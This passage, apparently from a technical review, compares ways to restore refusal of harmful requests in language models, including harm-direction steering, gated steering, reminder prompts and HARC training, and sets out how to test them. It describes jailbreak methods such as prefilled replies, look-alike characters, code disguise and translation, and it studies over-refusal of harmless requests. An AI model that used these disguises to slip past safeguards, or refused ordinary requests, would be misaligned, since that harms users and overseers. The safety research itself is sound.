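| Attention update cut to a quarter | 37% | 1.92 |
| Expert block doubled | 50% | 2.16 |
| Shared expert tripled | 0% | 23.7 |

Halving the attention update clearly worked best. It restored over half of the refusals, reduced fluency only slightly, and made the model refuse only 1 of 35 harmless requests. The 50% figure for doubling the expert block comes from only six requests, and the replies were degraded. Editing only the few attention heads that seemed most responsible had almost no side effects but restored almost no refusals.

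Harm steering restored more refusals than damping, 65% against 54%, but the two figures come from different sets of requests, and Kompella and Mahajan never measured perplexity under steering. One practical advantage of damping is that an operator could build it permanently into the weights, because halving the matrix that produces the attention update should have the same effect as halving the update itself. However, damping acts on every request and doesn't use the harm signal.

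It is uncertain how well damping works in other models. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, an attention step also opposed refusal, and damping it left perplexity unchanged. But Kompella and Mahajan do not report how many refusals the damping restored.

### When the attacker starts the reply

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, had much less success with the harm direction. The experiments used Qwen2.5 1.5B under an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the reply. The attack reduced refusal of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. The attacker's words come after the prompt and cannot change the harm reading at its end, so this looks like an ideal case for using the harm signal to restore refusal.

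Kwon added the harm direction at several layers and strengths. The best settings restored 71% to 83% of refusals, but the model also refused 40% to 50% of harmless requests. Stronger steering produced broken text.

A monitor that only read the same signal flagged every harmful request and no ordinary harmless ones. Kwon concludes that the direction is useful for detecting harm but not for selectively restoring refusal.

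The monitor's perfect test result is weak evidence that it would work on other requests, because the test requests resembled its training data. It gave harmful requests an average score of 0.97 when they came from the source used in training, but only 0.49 when they came from XSTest. It also flagged 12% of XSTest's harmless questions, and training on a second source of harmful requests raised that to 64%. The monitor is immune only to attacks that leave the prompt unchanged, so rewording or encoding a request could still change its score.

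A second experiment kept the layer and strength fixed and changed only where the vector was applied. The table also includes a stronger setting and a random control.

| Vector and location | Strength | Harmful refused | Harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm direction, prompt and reply | 1 | 58% | 40% |
| Harm direction, reply only | 1 | 48% | 12% |
| Harm direction, reply only | 1.5 | 74% | 28% |
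| Random direction, reply only | 1 | 14% | 3% |

Steering only the reply is much more selective because, according to Kwon, steering the user's text toward harm makes a harmless request look harmful. Within the reply, steering the first half worked as well as steering all of it, while steering the second half restored only 6% of refusals, even at double strength. The steering also had to cover the attacker's opening words, since steering only the words the model wrote restored at most 3% of refusals.

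A vector for the whole difference between refusing and complying worked better. Kwon averaged the activations early in the reply, separately for refusals and for replies that complied under attack, and took the difference. Adding this vector early in the reply restored 74% of refusals on new requests, while refusals of harmless requests rose only from 12% to 18%. A random vector restored none. In Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, the same method restored 69%. The method is closer to adding a refusal direction than to adding a harm direction. The replies were only 18 tokens long, too short to show whether the refusal would last. The harmless requests also came with the attacker's opening words, so the side effects in ordinary conversations are unknown.

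### Why the two studies disagree

Where the direction is added probably explains part of the difference. Kompella and Mahajan changed only the newest token at each step, which leaves almost all of the user's text alone, and Kwon's comparison shows how much that can help. But for Kwon's main sweep, the main text describes adding the direction at all positions, while an appendix describes adding it only in the reply. If the appendix is right, location cannot explain why 40% to 50% of harmless requests were refused in the best settings.

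The vectors also seem to have differed in strength. Kwon scaled the harm direction to the length of the activations, so at strength 1 the added vector was apparently about as long as the activation. In Sarvam-30B, it was only about a quarter as long. A larger vector is more likely to swamp the existing differences between harmful and harmless requests, but halving the strength restored no refusals in Kwon's case.

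Qwen may have needed a strong push because of the attack. To refuse, it had to reverse a reply that had already agreed to help. Sarvam-30B wrote its own opening, and some of its failures may already have been close to refusals. It is also about twenty times larger, and it reasons before it answers, so a small push has many steps in which to take effect.

The results are compatible. Adding a harm direction may work when refusal is weak but fail when an attacker has forced the model to start complying. Repeating the prefilled-reply attack on Sarvam-30B with Kompella and Mahajan's settings would test this.

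### Steering only when a detector fires

A gate can in principle avoid the cost to harmless requests. Conditional activation steering, or CAST, compares a request's activations with a condition vector built from harmful and harmless requests. With $s(h)$ as the match score, $\theta$ as the threshold and $r$ as the refusal direction:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \alpha r & \text{if } s(h) > \theta \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

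In Canesse and colleagues' version, the gate reads a single layer, between 15% and 50% of the way through the model. If the gate fires, CAST adds the same refusal direction as AST, at the same strength. The gate still has to detect whether a request is harmful, not just whether the model is about to refuse, or it won't fire on harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer.

AlphaSteer replaces the on-off gate with a gradual one:

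$$h' = h + \lambda\, \Delta P h$$

The matrix $P$ removes the parts of an activation that vary among harmless requests, $\Delta$ turns what remains into the refusal direction, and $\lambda$ sets the steering strength. Suppose each activation has two numbers and harmless requests usually vary only in the first. A harmless request at (3, 0) becomes (0, 0) after $P$, so AlphaSteer adds nothing. A harmful request at (3, 2) becomes (0, 2), which $\Delta$ turns into a full refusal vector. But an unusual harmless request at (3, 1) gets half that vector, which may be enough to make the model refuse.

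AdaSteer takes two readings from each request. One measures its position along a refusal direction, and the other its position along a harm direction, which contrasts harmless and harmful requests that the model answered. Each reading sets the strength of an added vector through a fitted linear rule:

$$\lambda_{\text{refuse}} = w_1\, p_{\text{refusal}} + b_1, \qquad \lambda_{\text{comply}} = w_2\, p_{\text{harm}} + b_2$$

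The second vector is meant to undo refusals of harmless requests. In Canesse and colleagues' version, both vectors lie along the refusal direction, so the harm reading affects only how much refusal AdaSteer adds or removes. This comes close to making refusal follow harm, but a formula outside the model links the two.

The table gives refusal rates for the harmful requests and then for similar harmless ones. Llama 4 Scout is a mixture-of-experts model with 109 billion parameters.

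| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% / 1.4% | 32.2% / 0.8% | 31.2% / 2.9% | 18.2% / 1.2% | 18.0% / 1.4% |
| AST | 95.6% / 33.2% | 89.9% / 36.8% | 88.4% / 52.2% | 87.1% / 71.6% | 62.5% / 5.5% |
| CAST | 82.5% / 17.6% | 67.5% / 8.6% | 81.5% / 29.2% | 58.5% / 23.2% | 44.6% / 5.4% |
| AdaSteer | 87.9% / 15.6% | 77.2% / 4.0% | 88.5% / 34.7% | 87.6% / 13.3% | 73.6% / 15.8% |
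| AlphaSteer | 92.5% / 5.8% | 73.2% / 4.2% | 87.7% / 26.2% | 65.8% / 5.2% | 79.7% / 25.2% |

AlphaSteer and AdaSteer are the best of the four methods on the smaller models, with average harm gaps of 69 and 68 points. CAST averages 53, AST 42 and the unsteered models 29. The ranking changes on Llama 4 Scout, where plain AST has a gap of 57 points, about the same as AdaSteer's and slightly better than AlphaSteer's. An operator therefore can't rely on results from small models to choose a method for a large one.

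CAST did the least damage to general knowledge, losing at most 3.4 points on MMLU, while AdaSteer and AlphaSteer each lost between 2.5 and 12. AlphaSteer's loss is surprising because the method is supposed to leave harmless requests alone. Exam questions may be too unlike its harmless training requests for $P$ to remove them fully. A model can also do well on MMLU and still over-refuse. On Llama 3.1 8B, CAST lowered the MMLU score by only 0.07 points but raised refusals of harmless neighbours from 2.9% to 29.2%. Most of that increase came from requests with the same structure as a harmful one, while in Gemma more of it came from requests that shared alarming words with a harmful one.

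AST and CAST use the same vector and strength, so comparing them isolates the effect of the gate. In Gemma, the gate cut refusals of harmless neighbours from 71.6% to 23.2%, but it also cut refusals of harmful requests from 87.1% to 58.5%. A better detector would improve this trade-off more than a better refusal direction would.

Canesse and colleagues tuned all four methods on separate requests of the same types as the test requests, so unfamiliar disguises would probably be harder. CAST's poor results in Chua and colleagues' comparison with HARC also suggest this. CAST only slightly reduced Llama 3.1 8B's harmful replies to more heavily disguised requests, and it more than doubled refusals on XSTest. It can help only if its gate detects the harmful request, and reworded and code-disguised requests have low harm readings in this model. Average capability fell too, which suggests that the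 gate also fired on many ordinary prompts, so some of the weak results may be due to poor tuning.

### Choosing a reminder instead of a vector

Weng and colleagues used their recognition and refusal-writing scores to build Sentinel, which changes the prompt based on the model's activations. Before the reply begins, a classifier uses the scores from several layers to predict whether the request is harmful and whether the model is about to refuse it. Based on these predictions, Sentinel adds a reminder to be safe, a reminder to be helpful, both or neither after the user's request.

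The reminder was tested on eight models that answer without reasoning. The test used attacks that had already succeeded and borderline harmless requests that had already been refused, so without a reminder, the attack success and refusal rates are high by design.

| Reminder | Attacks that succeed | Ordinary harmless requests refused | Borderline harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 0.0% | 88.7% |
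| Always safety | 30.5% | 2.9% | 85.2% |
| Always helpfulness | 68.2% | 0.0% | 60.0% |
| Always both | 45.7% | 0.1% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by recognition only | 39.9% | 0.0% | 74.3% |
| Chosen by refusal writing only | 37.2% | 0.3% | 67.5% |
| Chosen by both scores | 35.2% | 0.1% | 55.7% |

Using both scores gives the best balance between protection and false refusals. The recognition score adds little protection beyond the refusal-writing score, but it greatly reduces false refusals, presumably because it shows which refused requests were harmless.

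The reminder to be helpful also cut the attack success rate, from 96% to 68%. Since that reminder doesn't ask for caution, any extra text at the end may be enough to disrupt many of these attacks, and some of Sentinel's benefit could have the same cause. Weng and colleagues could test this by adding neutral text of the same length. Attackers who knew about the reminders might also adapt.

### What a gate repairs

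Like a separate classifier, a gate connects a detector to refusal outside the model and doesn't change the model's own link between recognising harm and refusing. This is true even of Sentinel, which relies on the model to refuse after a reminder. The improved harm gap therefore measures the whole system, and a claim to have repaired the model should rest on tests with the gate switched off.

An operator with a good detector could more simply return a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires. Steering is worth the extra trouble only if the model can still answer some harmless requests that the detector flags, or if the system can also undo false refusals. Canesse and colleagues did not compare their methods with simple blocking, but Weng and colleagues compared Sentinel with blocking by Llama Guard 3. Llama Guard 3 let through fewer attacks (26.6% against 35.2%), but 92.5% of the borderline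 harmless requests were refused, because a filter that only blocks cannot reverse a refusal.

### Reasoning and side effects

Steering may be less reliable in models that reason before they answer. In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) found that the written reasoning of one 8-billion-parameter model partly counteracted a change to its refusal direction. They tested only weakening refusal, so we can only guess that reasoning would also counteract an attempt to restore it. If it does, a vector added after the reasoning could fail because the text already leads towards complying. Steering from the first reasoning token would then be safer, which is consistent with the success of steering Sarvam-30B at every step.

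Steering for other purposes can also undo a repair. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, steered three older models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards harmless goals, such as answering more readily or replying in JSON, a structured data format. The steering worked. In Gemma 7B, for example, it cut refusals of harmless requests from 18% to 1% and raised the share of valid JSON replies from 69% to 81%. But it also made the models more likely to answer harmful requests.

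Xiong and colleagues think this happens because the vectors make the first words of a refusal less likely. That effect is unsurprising for a vector meant to make the model answer more readily, but the JSON vector had no obvious connection to safety. An operator who adds any steering vector should therefore measure refusals again with all the vectors on.

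## Testing behaviour: harmful and harmless requests, plain and disguised

Most tests of disguised requests report only the share of harmful requests that the model refuses. A high share doesn't show that refusal depends on whether a request is harmful, because a model that refuses every disguised request, including harmless ones, also scores high.

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* describes a test that exposes such a model. Its Northeastern University researchers looked for earlier tests of this kind in 11 papers on attacks that transform a request and in two standard over-refusal benchmarks. Only one of the 13 transformed harmless requests and reported how often models wrongly treated them as unsafe. That rate reached 40% in GPT-OSS-20B.

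### The test

1. Take the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench and their 100 harmless partners. Each pair shares a theme, such as defamation, so a model can't separate them by topic.

2. Send every request in three forms: in plain text, in the attack's template with the wording unchanged, and fully encoded in the same template. The template is a short wrapper telling the model that the text is encoded. This gives six groups of 100 replies.

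3. Ask the model to restate the encoded requests, both harmful and harmless, to check that it can read them.

4. Have a language model judge whether each reply is a refusal. For each form, calculate the harm gap, where $r$ is a refusal rate:

$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

5. Recalculate the gap without the replies that merely echo the encoded text. Discard the result if the gap moves by more than its margin of error.

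The researchers tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their main encoding for disguising requests replaces some Latin letters with Cyrillic ones that look the same. The table gives the refusal rate for harmful requests, the rate for harmless requests, and the gap between them in percentage points.

| Model | Plain text | Gap | Look-alike characters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% / 10% | 82 | 99% / 99% | 0 |
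| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% / 11% | 81 | 91% / 30% | 61 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% / 16% | 79 | 93% / 48% | 45 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 38% / 1% | 37 | 91% / 63% | 28 |

Llama refuses encoded harmful and harmless requests equally often, though it would look like the safest model if judged on the harmful ones alone. Qwen keeps three-quarters of its plain-text gap between the two refusal rates. Across the models, refusal rates for harmful requests differ by 57 points in plain text but by only 8 points under the encoding, and four identical models would differ by about 4 points by chance. The rates for encoded harmless requests differ by 69 points, so nearly all the information about the models comes from these requests, which most testers leave out.

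All four models could restate 88% to 98% of the harmful look-alike requests, so Llama's failure isn't due to an inability to read them. Three of the models restated the harmless look-alikes about as well, but Tülu restated 78% of them, compared with 88% of the harmful ones.

### Separating the template from the characters

An encoded prompt differs from a plain one in both its characters and its template. The template-only form makes it possible to split the loss between them:

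$$\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{encoded}} = (\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{template}}) + (\Delta_{\text{template}} - \Delta_{\text{encoded}})$$

These figures come from a separate run, so some differ slightly from those above. All are in percentage points.

| Model | Plain gap | Template-only gap | Encoded gap | Lost to template | Lost to characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 | 16 | −1 | 67 | 17 |
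| Qwen2.5 7B | 82 | 80 | 55 | 2 | 25 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 80 | 52 | 43 | 28 | 9 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 36 | 48 | 27 | −12 | 21 |

When harmless requests were put in the template but still worded in ordinary English, Llama refused 83% of them, up from 10%. The template therefore accounts for most of Llama's loss. The template made almost no difference to Qwen, whose loss comes from the characters. Mistral's apparent improvement could be due to chance.

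The split affects the choice of repair. Converting look-alike letters back to ordinary ones before the text reaches the model should restore nearly all of Qwen's gap but would leave Llama's at about 16 points.

The template-only form is an imperfect control because its template falsely describes plain text as encoded. Llama may be reacting partly to that description. Testing a neutral wrapper of similar length would show how much of the reaction comes from it.

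### Why a second encoding gave different results

The Northeastern researchers tried seven encodings. Five failed the reading or echo check on at least three of the four models. The other two, one of which was a mathematical bold alphabet, passed both checks on more than one model.

| Model | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Gap | Look-alike gap in the same run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 41% | 18 | 0 |
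| Qwen2.5 7B | 86% | 9% | 77 | 59 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 44% | 6% | 38 | 42 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 100% | 100% | Undefined | 25 |

Mistral could not restate any of the bold text, so it refused because it could not read the requests. Without the decoding check, it would have looked like the safest of the four models.

The other three models restated all the bold text, so an inability to read it doesn't explain why Llama refused so many fewer requests in this encoding. The reason is unknown. The look-alike template alone made Llama refuse 99% of harmful requests and 83% of harmless ones. Each encoding has its own template, and Llama may react less to the bold one. If it reacts just as strongly, the bold characters must have lowered refusals. Testing each template alone would settle the question. Until then, a result on one encoding is weak evidence about another, even in the same model.

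Tülu has a similar gap in both encodings, but for opposite reasons. It refuses too many harmless requests written in look-alike characters, and it fails to refuse 56% of harmful requests written in bold letters. Testers should therefore report both refusal rates alongside the gap.

### Readiness to refuse

*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) separates a model's ability to tell harmful from harmless requests from its general readiness to refuse. It uses two measures from signal detection theory. Let $H$ be the refusal rate on harmful requests and $F$ the rate on harmless ones, after adding 0.5 to each count of refusals and 1 to each number of requests to avoid infinite values. With $\Phi^{-1}$ as the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution:

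$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\Phi^{-1}(H) + \Phi^{-1}(F)\big]$$

A higher $d'$ means better discrimination, and a lower $c$ means greater readiness to refuse. Applying the formulas to the first table above gives Llama a $d'$ of 2.64 and a $c$ of −0.06 in plain text, and a $d'$ of 0 and a $c$ of −2.17 in look-alike characters. With look-alike characters, Llama no longer discriminates between harmful and harmless requests and is far more ready to refuse.

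Mistral shows why the second pair of measures is useful. Its harm gap fell by only 9 points, which could be chance, but its $d'$ fell from 1.87 to 0.99 and its $c$ from 1.24 to −0.82. In plain text, Mistral was biased against refusing, so its harm gap understated how well it distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The plain-text $d'$ is imprecise, though, because it depends on a single refusal among 100 harmless requests. The measure also assumes that the model's underlying scores for harmful and harmless requests are normally distributed with equal spread.

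### Chance and repeated runs

With $n$ requests of each kind, the 95% margin of error on a harm gap is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{r_{\text{harmful}}(1-r_{\text{harmful}}) + r_{\text{harmless}}(1-r_{\text{harmless}})}{n}}$$

The margin of error is 11 points for Qwen's 61-point gap on requests written in look-alike characters. When both rates are near 50%, the margin is 14 points with 100 requests of each kind, 10 with 200 and 7 with 400.

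A before-and-after test can be more precise, because both versions of the model receive the same requests. A paired bootstrap draws a random sample of these requests, with repeats allowed, and calculates the change in the harm gap. After thousands of draws, the middle 95% of the results gives the confidence interval. The Northeastern researchers used this method to find that Tülu's encoded gap rose during post-training, although its refusals of harmful requests, taken alone, showed no clear change.

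For a single refusal rate, McNemar's test uses only the requests whose verdict changed. If a repair turns seven answers into refusals and no refusals into answers, the probability of a result this one-sided by chance is $2 \times 0.5^7$, or 0.016. Both methods need the verdict on each request. The researchers had saved these verdicts only for the encoded form, so they had to use wider, unpaired intervals for the template comparison.

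Repeating a test also changes the result slightly, even if the model always picks its most likely next token. When the researchers reran the same models, only 12% to 58% of replies were identical, and the harm gap moved by 1 to 6 points. With 100 requests per group, they treat differences below about 15 points as unresolved, so a 5-point improvement in the gap in one run does not show that a repair works.

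### Failed answers that look like refusals

All these figures depend on what the judge counts as a refusal. The Northeastern researchers instructed their judge to count replies that merely repeat the request or are irrelevant to it. When they gave it bare encoded text in place of a reply, it classified the text as a refusal in all 1,500 trials.

Echoes made up 11 of Llama's replies to harmful look-alike requests and 26 of its replies to harmless ones. Removing them moved the gap by only 0.2 points, but irrelevant replies remained. Two other language models labelled a sample of the study's replies, and their labels imply that 49% to 63% of the counted refusals were echoes or irrelevant answers. Llama's 99% refusal rate may be partly a failure to engage with the request. A model that openly declines everything and one that produces only useless text would both show a gap of zero, but they need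 different repairs.

The same confusion arises across languages. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, gave ten models harmful requests, each with a web address that the model could fetch before answering. When a judge scored an answer as not harmful, another language model sorted it into one of four groups: a genuine refusal, an excuse about language, a failed answer (generic, garbled or based on a misunderstanding), or a harmful answer that the judge had missed.

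Four open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters often failed when they had to answer in another language. In Chinese and Hindi, 40.0% of their non-harmful answers were refusals and 51.5% were language excuses or failed answers. In Igbo and Swahili, 17.9% were refusals and 79.2% were excuses or failures. Some generic answers counted as failures may have withheld help deliberately. Excluding these lowers the share of excuses and failures to 34.5% in Chinese and Hindi and 62.5% in Igbo and Swahili. In the larger open models and the commercial ones, at least 70% of non-harmful answers were refusals in every language.

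When Nawal and colleagues translated the requests into Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, the small models gave fewer harmful answers, mostly because they didn't understand the requests. Harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to an average of 52.7% in the four languages, while failed answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0% and refusals stayed at about 25%. In a separate check, the models correctly summarised the goal of 99.2% of the requests in English but only 10.0% to 48.4% in the other languages. Leaving copyright requests aside, harmful answers fell only on requests that the models didn't understand, from 63.8% to 53.7%. However, nobody checked the automated labels of answer types against human ones.

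Four commercial models fetched the page for 39.1% of harmful requests in English and 73.3% in Igbo. They fetched it for about 95% of harmless requests in both languages, so the gap between harmless and harmful requests was 56.5 percentage points in English and 22.0 in Igbo.

### Refusals that miss the hazard

An open refusal can also have little to do with the harm in a request. *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026), a study of models that read both images and text, used a language model to judge separately whether each reply shows awareness of the specific hazard and whether it withholds the requested help, giving four possible outcomes.

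| | Withholds help | Gives help |
|---|---|---|
| Shows awareness of the hazard | Genuine refusal | Informed compliance |
| Shows no awareness | Blind refusal | Deflection |

An ordinary safety judge would accept blind refusals, including refusals from a damaged model that doesn't understand the request. Informed compliance is the most direct visible sign that a model recognises harm but doesn't refuse. Deflection includes answering an innocent reading of the request, as when a probe-trained model was asked about a bomb and gave a chicken fajita recipe.

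The judge is given the image, the request and the reply, but not the model's activations, so it can't establish what the model recognised internally. A bare "I can't help with that" counts as a blind refusal even if the model's harm signal was strong. Training on refusals that explain themselves could also raise the share of genuine refusals simply by teaching the model to write explanations. A change in this share therefore still needs to be checked with tests on the activations.

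### Phrase lists and yes-or-no judges

The simplest judge is a list of phrases. Park and colleagues count a reply as a refusal if it contains any of ten phrases, such as "i cannot" or "advise against". This method would miscount a helpful answer saying that dentists advise against brushing too hard, and it would miss a refusal in Hindi. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the reply contains none of about 30 refusal phrases, so the fajita recipe would count as a successful attack.

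Asking a language model whether an attack succeeded can be almost as crude. The Northeastern researchers tried such a judge on replies to plain harmless requests, which involved no attack, and it counted 61% to 70% of them as successful attacks. On harmful requests, the success rate it gave was within one percentage point of the share of replies that were not refusals. The researchers therefore reported no attack success rates.

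Better judges still tend to overstate harm. In *SARSteer* (2025), people checked 500 verdicts and found that the judge had called 43 safe replies unsafe and only 3 unsafe replies safe. All 43 began with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining how to prevent the danger. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3 agreed with human raters on 94.8% of 97 replies and overstated the attack's success in all five disagreements. *RASET* (2026) found that judges that ignore the quality of a reply also count broken text as successful attacks. Its automatic scores agreed best with people when a reply had to break the safety rules, be readable and contain useful detail to count as a success.

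A language-model judge that agrees well with human labels on ordinary test replies may not do so on replies a model gives under attack. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such judges did only slightly better than chance, on average, on 6,442 human-labelled replies. A tester should therefore check the judge on the repaired model's replies to each type of disguised request.

Incoherent text can count as a refusal under one judge and as a successful attack under another, so a repair that makes a model incoherent could appear to help or to do damage. Lee and colleagues filter out such text automatically, but their rules suit long replies in English. The rules reject any reply under 15 characters, which would include "I can't help.", and any reply with more than 12% non-Latin letters, which would include a good answer in Hindi.

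### A minimum test

The table below gives a reasonable minimum for judging a repair. It includes 200 matched pairs, which keeps the margin of error on each harm gap to 10 points or less. JailbreakBench has only 100, so a tester has to write or find more. The tester should also choose the disguises and adjust the judge using requests separate from the test pairs, which the Northeastern researchers did not do.

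A successful repair reduces harmful help and widens the harm gap on disguised requests, without reducing the share of harmless requests that the model answers properly. If harmful help falls only because more answers fail, the model has become less capable and is no better at refusing.

| Test | Minimum sample | What to record before and after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 200 harmful requests and 200 matched harmless ones | Both refusal rates, the harm gap and $d'$ |
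| Template only, for disguises that have one | The same 400 requests in each template | The same measures |
| Full disguise | The same 400 requests in at least three disguises, including one absent from the repair's training | The same measures |
| Reading | The same 400 requests in each disguise | Share restated correctly, separately for harmful and harmless requests |
| Type of reply | Every reply | Shares of harmful help, open refusals, proper answers and failed answers |
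| Recognition | Every open refusal of a harmful request | Share that shows awareness of the specific hazard |
| Check on the judge | 200 replies from each version, spread across forms and verdicts, with human labellers who don't know the version | Errors in each direction |
| Repeat run | Every form once more | Change in each harm gap |

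## How well the repairs work on disguised requests

HARC, which trains only on plain requests, also works well on reworded ones. In small models, it makes little difference on requests disguised as code. There is hardly any evidence on encoded requests, because researchers have mostly tested whether a probe can detect the harm, not whether a repaired model refuses.

The table lists the most direct test for each disguise. The last column shows whether the test could have detected a model that refuses every request in that disguise.

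| Disguise | What researchers tried | Result | Harmless requests in the same disguise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewording | HARC | Judge score 0.470 → 0.060 in Llama 3.1 8B | No |
| Code | HARC | 0.350 → 0.290 in Llama 3.1 8B, 0.688 → 0.242 in the 70B version | No |
| Look-alike characters | Tülu 3's ordinary post-training | Harm gap 20 → 46 points | Yes |
| Unfamiliar ciphers | Teaching the model the cipher | Probe AUC from about 0.6 to 0.98, with no measure of refusal | For detection only |
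| Indian languages | Adding the harm direction in Sarvam-30B | 65% of missing refusals restored | Yes, with 4% newly refused |

### Rewording

HARC works well against rewording at every model size. The judge score fell from 0.748 to 0.140 in Qwen2.5 7B, from 0.605 to 0.047 in Qwen2.5 72B and from 0.785 to 0.008 in Llama 3.1 70B. But ordinary fine-tuning on refusals did about as well in the smaller models, reaching 0.047 in Llama and 0.157 in Qwen. HARC's advantage here is that the model refuses fewer harmless requests.

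Chen and colleagues found that their steering defence worked against two quite different kinds of attack. Three of the six attacks they tested search automatically for effective wording or suffixes, and the other three wrap the request in a long template. None of the six uses a cipher, code or translation.

Neither group applied the same rewording or templates to harmless requests, nor did Shah and colleagues in their work on activation consistency training. This is a serious omission, because Mishra and colleagues' probe flagged 35% of harmless reworded requests when its threshold was set on plain ones.

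### Code disguise

The code disguise in HARC's tests comes from an earlier attack paper. According to the survey in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, that paper included no harmless requests in the same format, and Chua and colleagues didn't add any. The scores below therefore measure only how much harmful help the models gave.

| Training | Llama 8B, code | Llama 8B, rewording | Qwen 7B, code | Qwen 7B, rewording |
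|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.350 | 0.470 | 0.417 | 0.748 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.455 | 0.047 | 0.505 | 0.157 |
| Refusal text and KL anchor | 0.390 | 0.180 | 0.490 | 0.350 |
| DPO | 0.157 | 0.035 | 0.397 | 0.345 |
| Circuit Breakers | 0.277 | 0.117 | 0.392 | 0.515 |
| RepBend | 0.295 | 0.013 | 0.025 | 0.032 |
| CAST | 0.343 | 0.373 | 0.402 | 0.695 |
| HARC, request side only | 0.270 | 0.080 | 0.270 | 0.080 |
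| HARC, reply side only | 0.220 | 0.110 | 0.330 | 0.210 |
| Full HARC | 0.290 | 0.060 | 0.340 | 0.140 |
| HARC, then DPO | 0.060 | 0.000 | 0.190 | 0.350 |

HARC lowered the code score by 0.060 in Llama and 0.077 in Qwen. With 100 requests per score, the 95% margin of error on such a difference could be as large as 0.13, so neither drop is clearly real on its own.

The direction losses look more useful when compared with a fairer control, which is training on refusal text with a KL anchor but without those losses. This control training raised the code score in both models. Adding the direction losses lowered the score by 0.10 in Llama and 0.15 in Qwen, but nearly half of that reduction only reverses the increase caused by the refusal training.

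It is unclear why refusal training would make code-disguised requests more dangerous. The training data pairs refusals with plainly worded harmful requests and normal answers with ordinary conversation. A model might learn from this to associate refusal with plain, alarming wording, which code lacks. The increases are also small enough that chance could explain some of them, although all four changes are in the same direction.

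DPO alone did much better than HARC on Llama, at 0.157. Its loss directly lowers the probability of harmful answers, and an attack in code succeeds only if the model gives a harmful answer. DPO may therefore depend less on recognising the request. But it barely helped Qwen, and it made Llama refuse almost half of the harmless questions in XSTest.

HARC followed by DPO is the most promising combination. Its code scores, 0.060 in Llama and 0.190 in Qwen, are the lowest of any method that still answers most plain harmless requests. In Qwen, though, it does worse than HARC alone on rewording.

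A high refusal rate on plain text can be a poor predictor of how a model handles disguised requests. The RepBend version of Llama refused 88% of XSTest's harmless questions, yet it scored 0.295 on harmful requests disguised as code, about the same as HARC.

HARC lowered the code scores of the larger models, from 0.688 to 0.242 in Llama 70B and from 0.632 to 0.438 in Qwen 72B. Even after the repair, Qwen 72B gave more harmful help on code than the unrepaired 7B model. The large drop in Llama 70B may mean that bigger models recognise more of the harm in code, but Chua and colleagues report harm readings for code only in the two small models. Llama 70B may also have started refusing every request in code format, which could only be checked by testing it with harmless code requests.

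*CodeMimicry* (2026) mainly presents an attack, but it also supports the diagnosis in Llama 3 8B. Harmful requests that get past the model when disguised as code resemble harmless code along the refusal direction at every layer, and the model refuses more of them when steering is stronger.

### Does the loss neglect code-disguised requests?

Chua and colleagues think HARC does poorly on code because activations at a right angle to the harm and refusal directions produce almost no gradient, so training examples with such activations barely change the weights.

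The loss they describe has the opposite property. Let $h$ be an activation, $v$ a direction of length 1 and $\theta$ the angle between them. Then

$$\cos\theta = \frac{h\cdot v}{\lVert h\rVert}, \qquad \nabla_h \cos\theta = \frac{v}{\lVert h\rVert} - \frac{(h\cdot v)\,h}{\lVert h\rVert^3} = \frac{1}{\lVert h\rVert}\left(v - \cos\theta\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right)$$

The vector in the last bracket has squared length $1 - 2\cos^2\theta + \cos^2\theta = \sin^2\theta$, so

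$$\lVert \nabla_h \cos\theta \rVert = \frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h\rVert}$$

The gradient of a reading is longest when the activation is at a right angle to the direction, and zero when the activation already points along it. HARC pushes each reading on a harmful request up to 0.5, so its loss has a gradient of this length below 0.5 and none above. For an activation of length 5, the gradient has length 0.20 at a right angle, 0.18 at a cosine of 0.4 and zero at a cosine of 0.6. A harmful request with a harm reading of zero therefore gets the strongest push.

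Their explanation does not fit HARC's loss, which adds the harm and refusal terms. It would fit a loss that multiplied the two readings, because the gradient on the harm reading would then be proportional to the refusal reading and would vanish for a request with neither reading.

HARC's training data contained no code-disguised requests, but that doesn't fully explain its difficulty with them, because the data contained no reworded requests either and HARC handled those well. Reworded requests probably have more in common with plain harmful ones inside the model, since both are ordinary sentences on the same topic, so changes made for one affect the other. Ordinary fine-tuning supports this explanation. Its loss has no cosine, yet in Llama it cut the rewording score to 0.047 while the code score rose to 0.455. The difficulty with code therefore doesn't depend on HARC's loss.

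A direct test would add code-disguised requests, both harmful and harmless, to the training data and leave the loss unchanged. If the gradient were the problem, the score on code-disguised requests should hardly change. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

### Ciphers and reading

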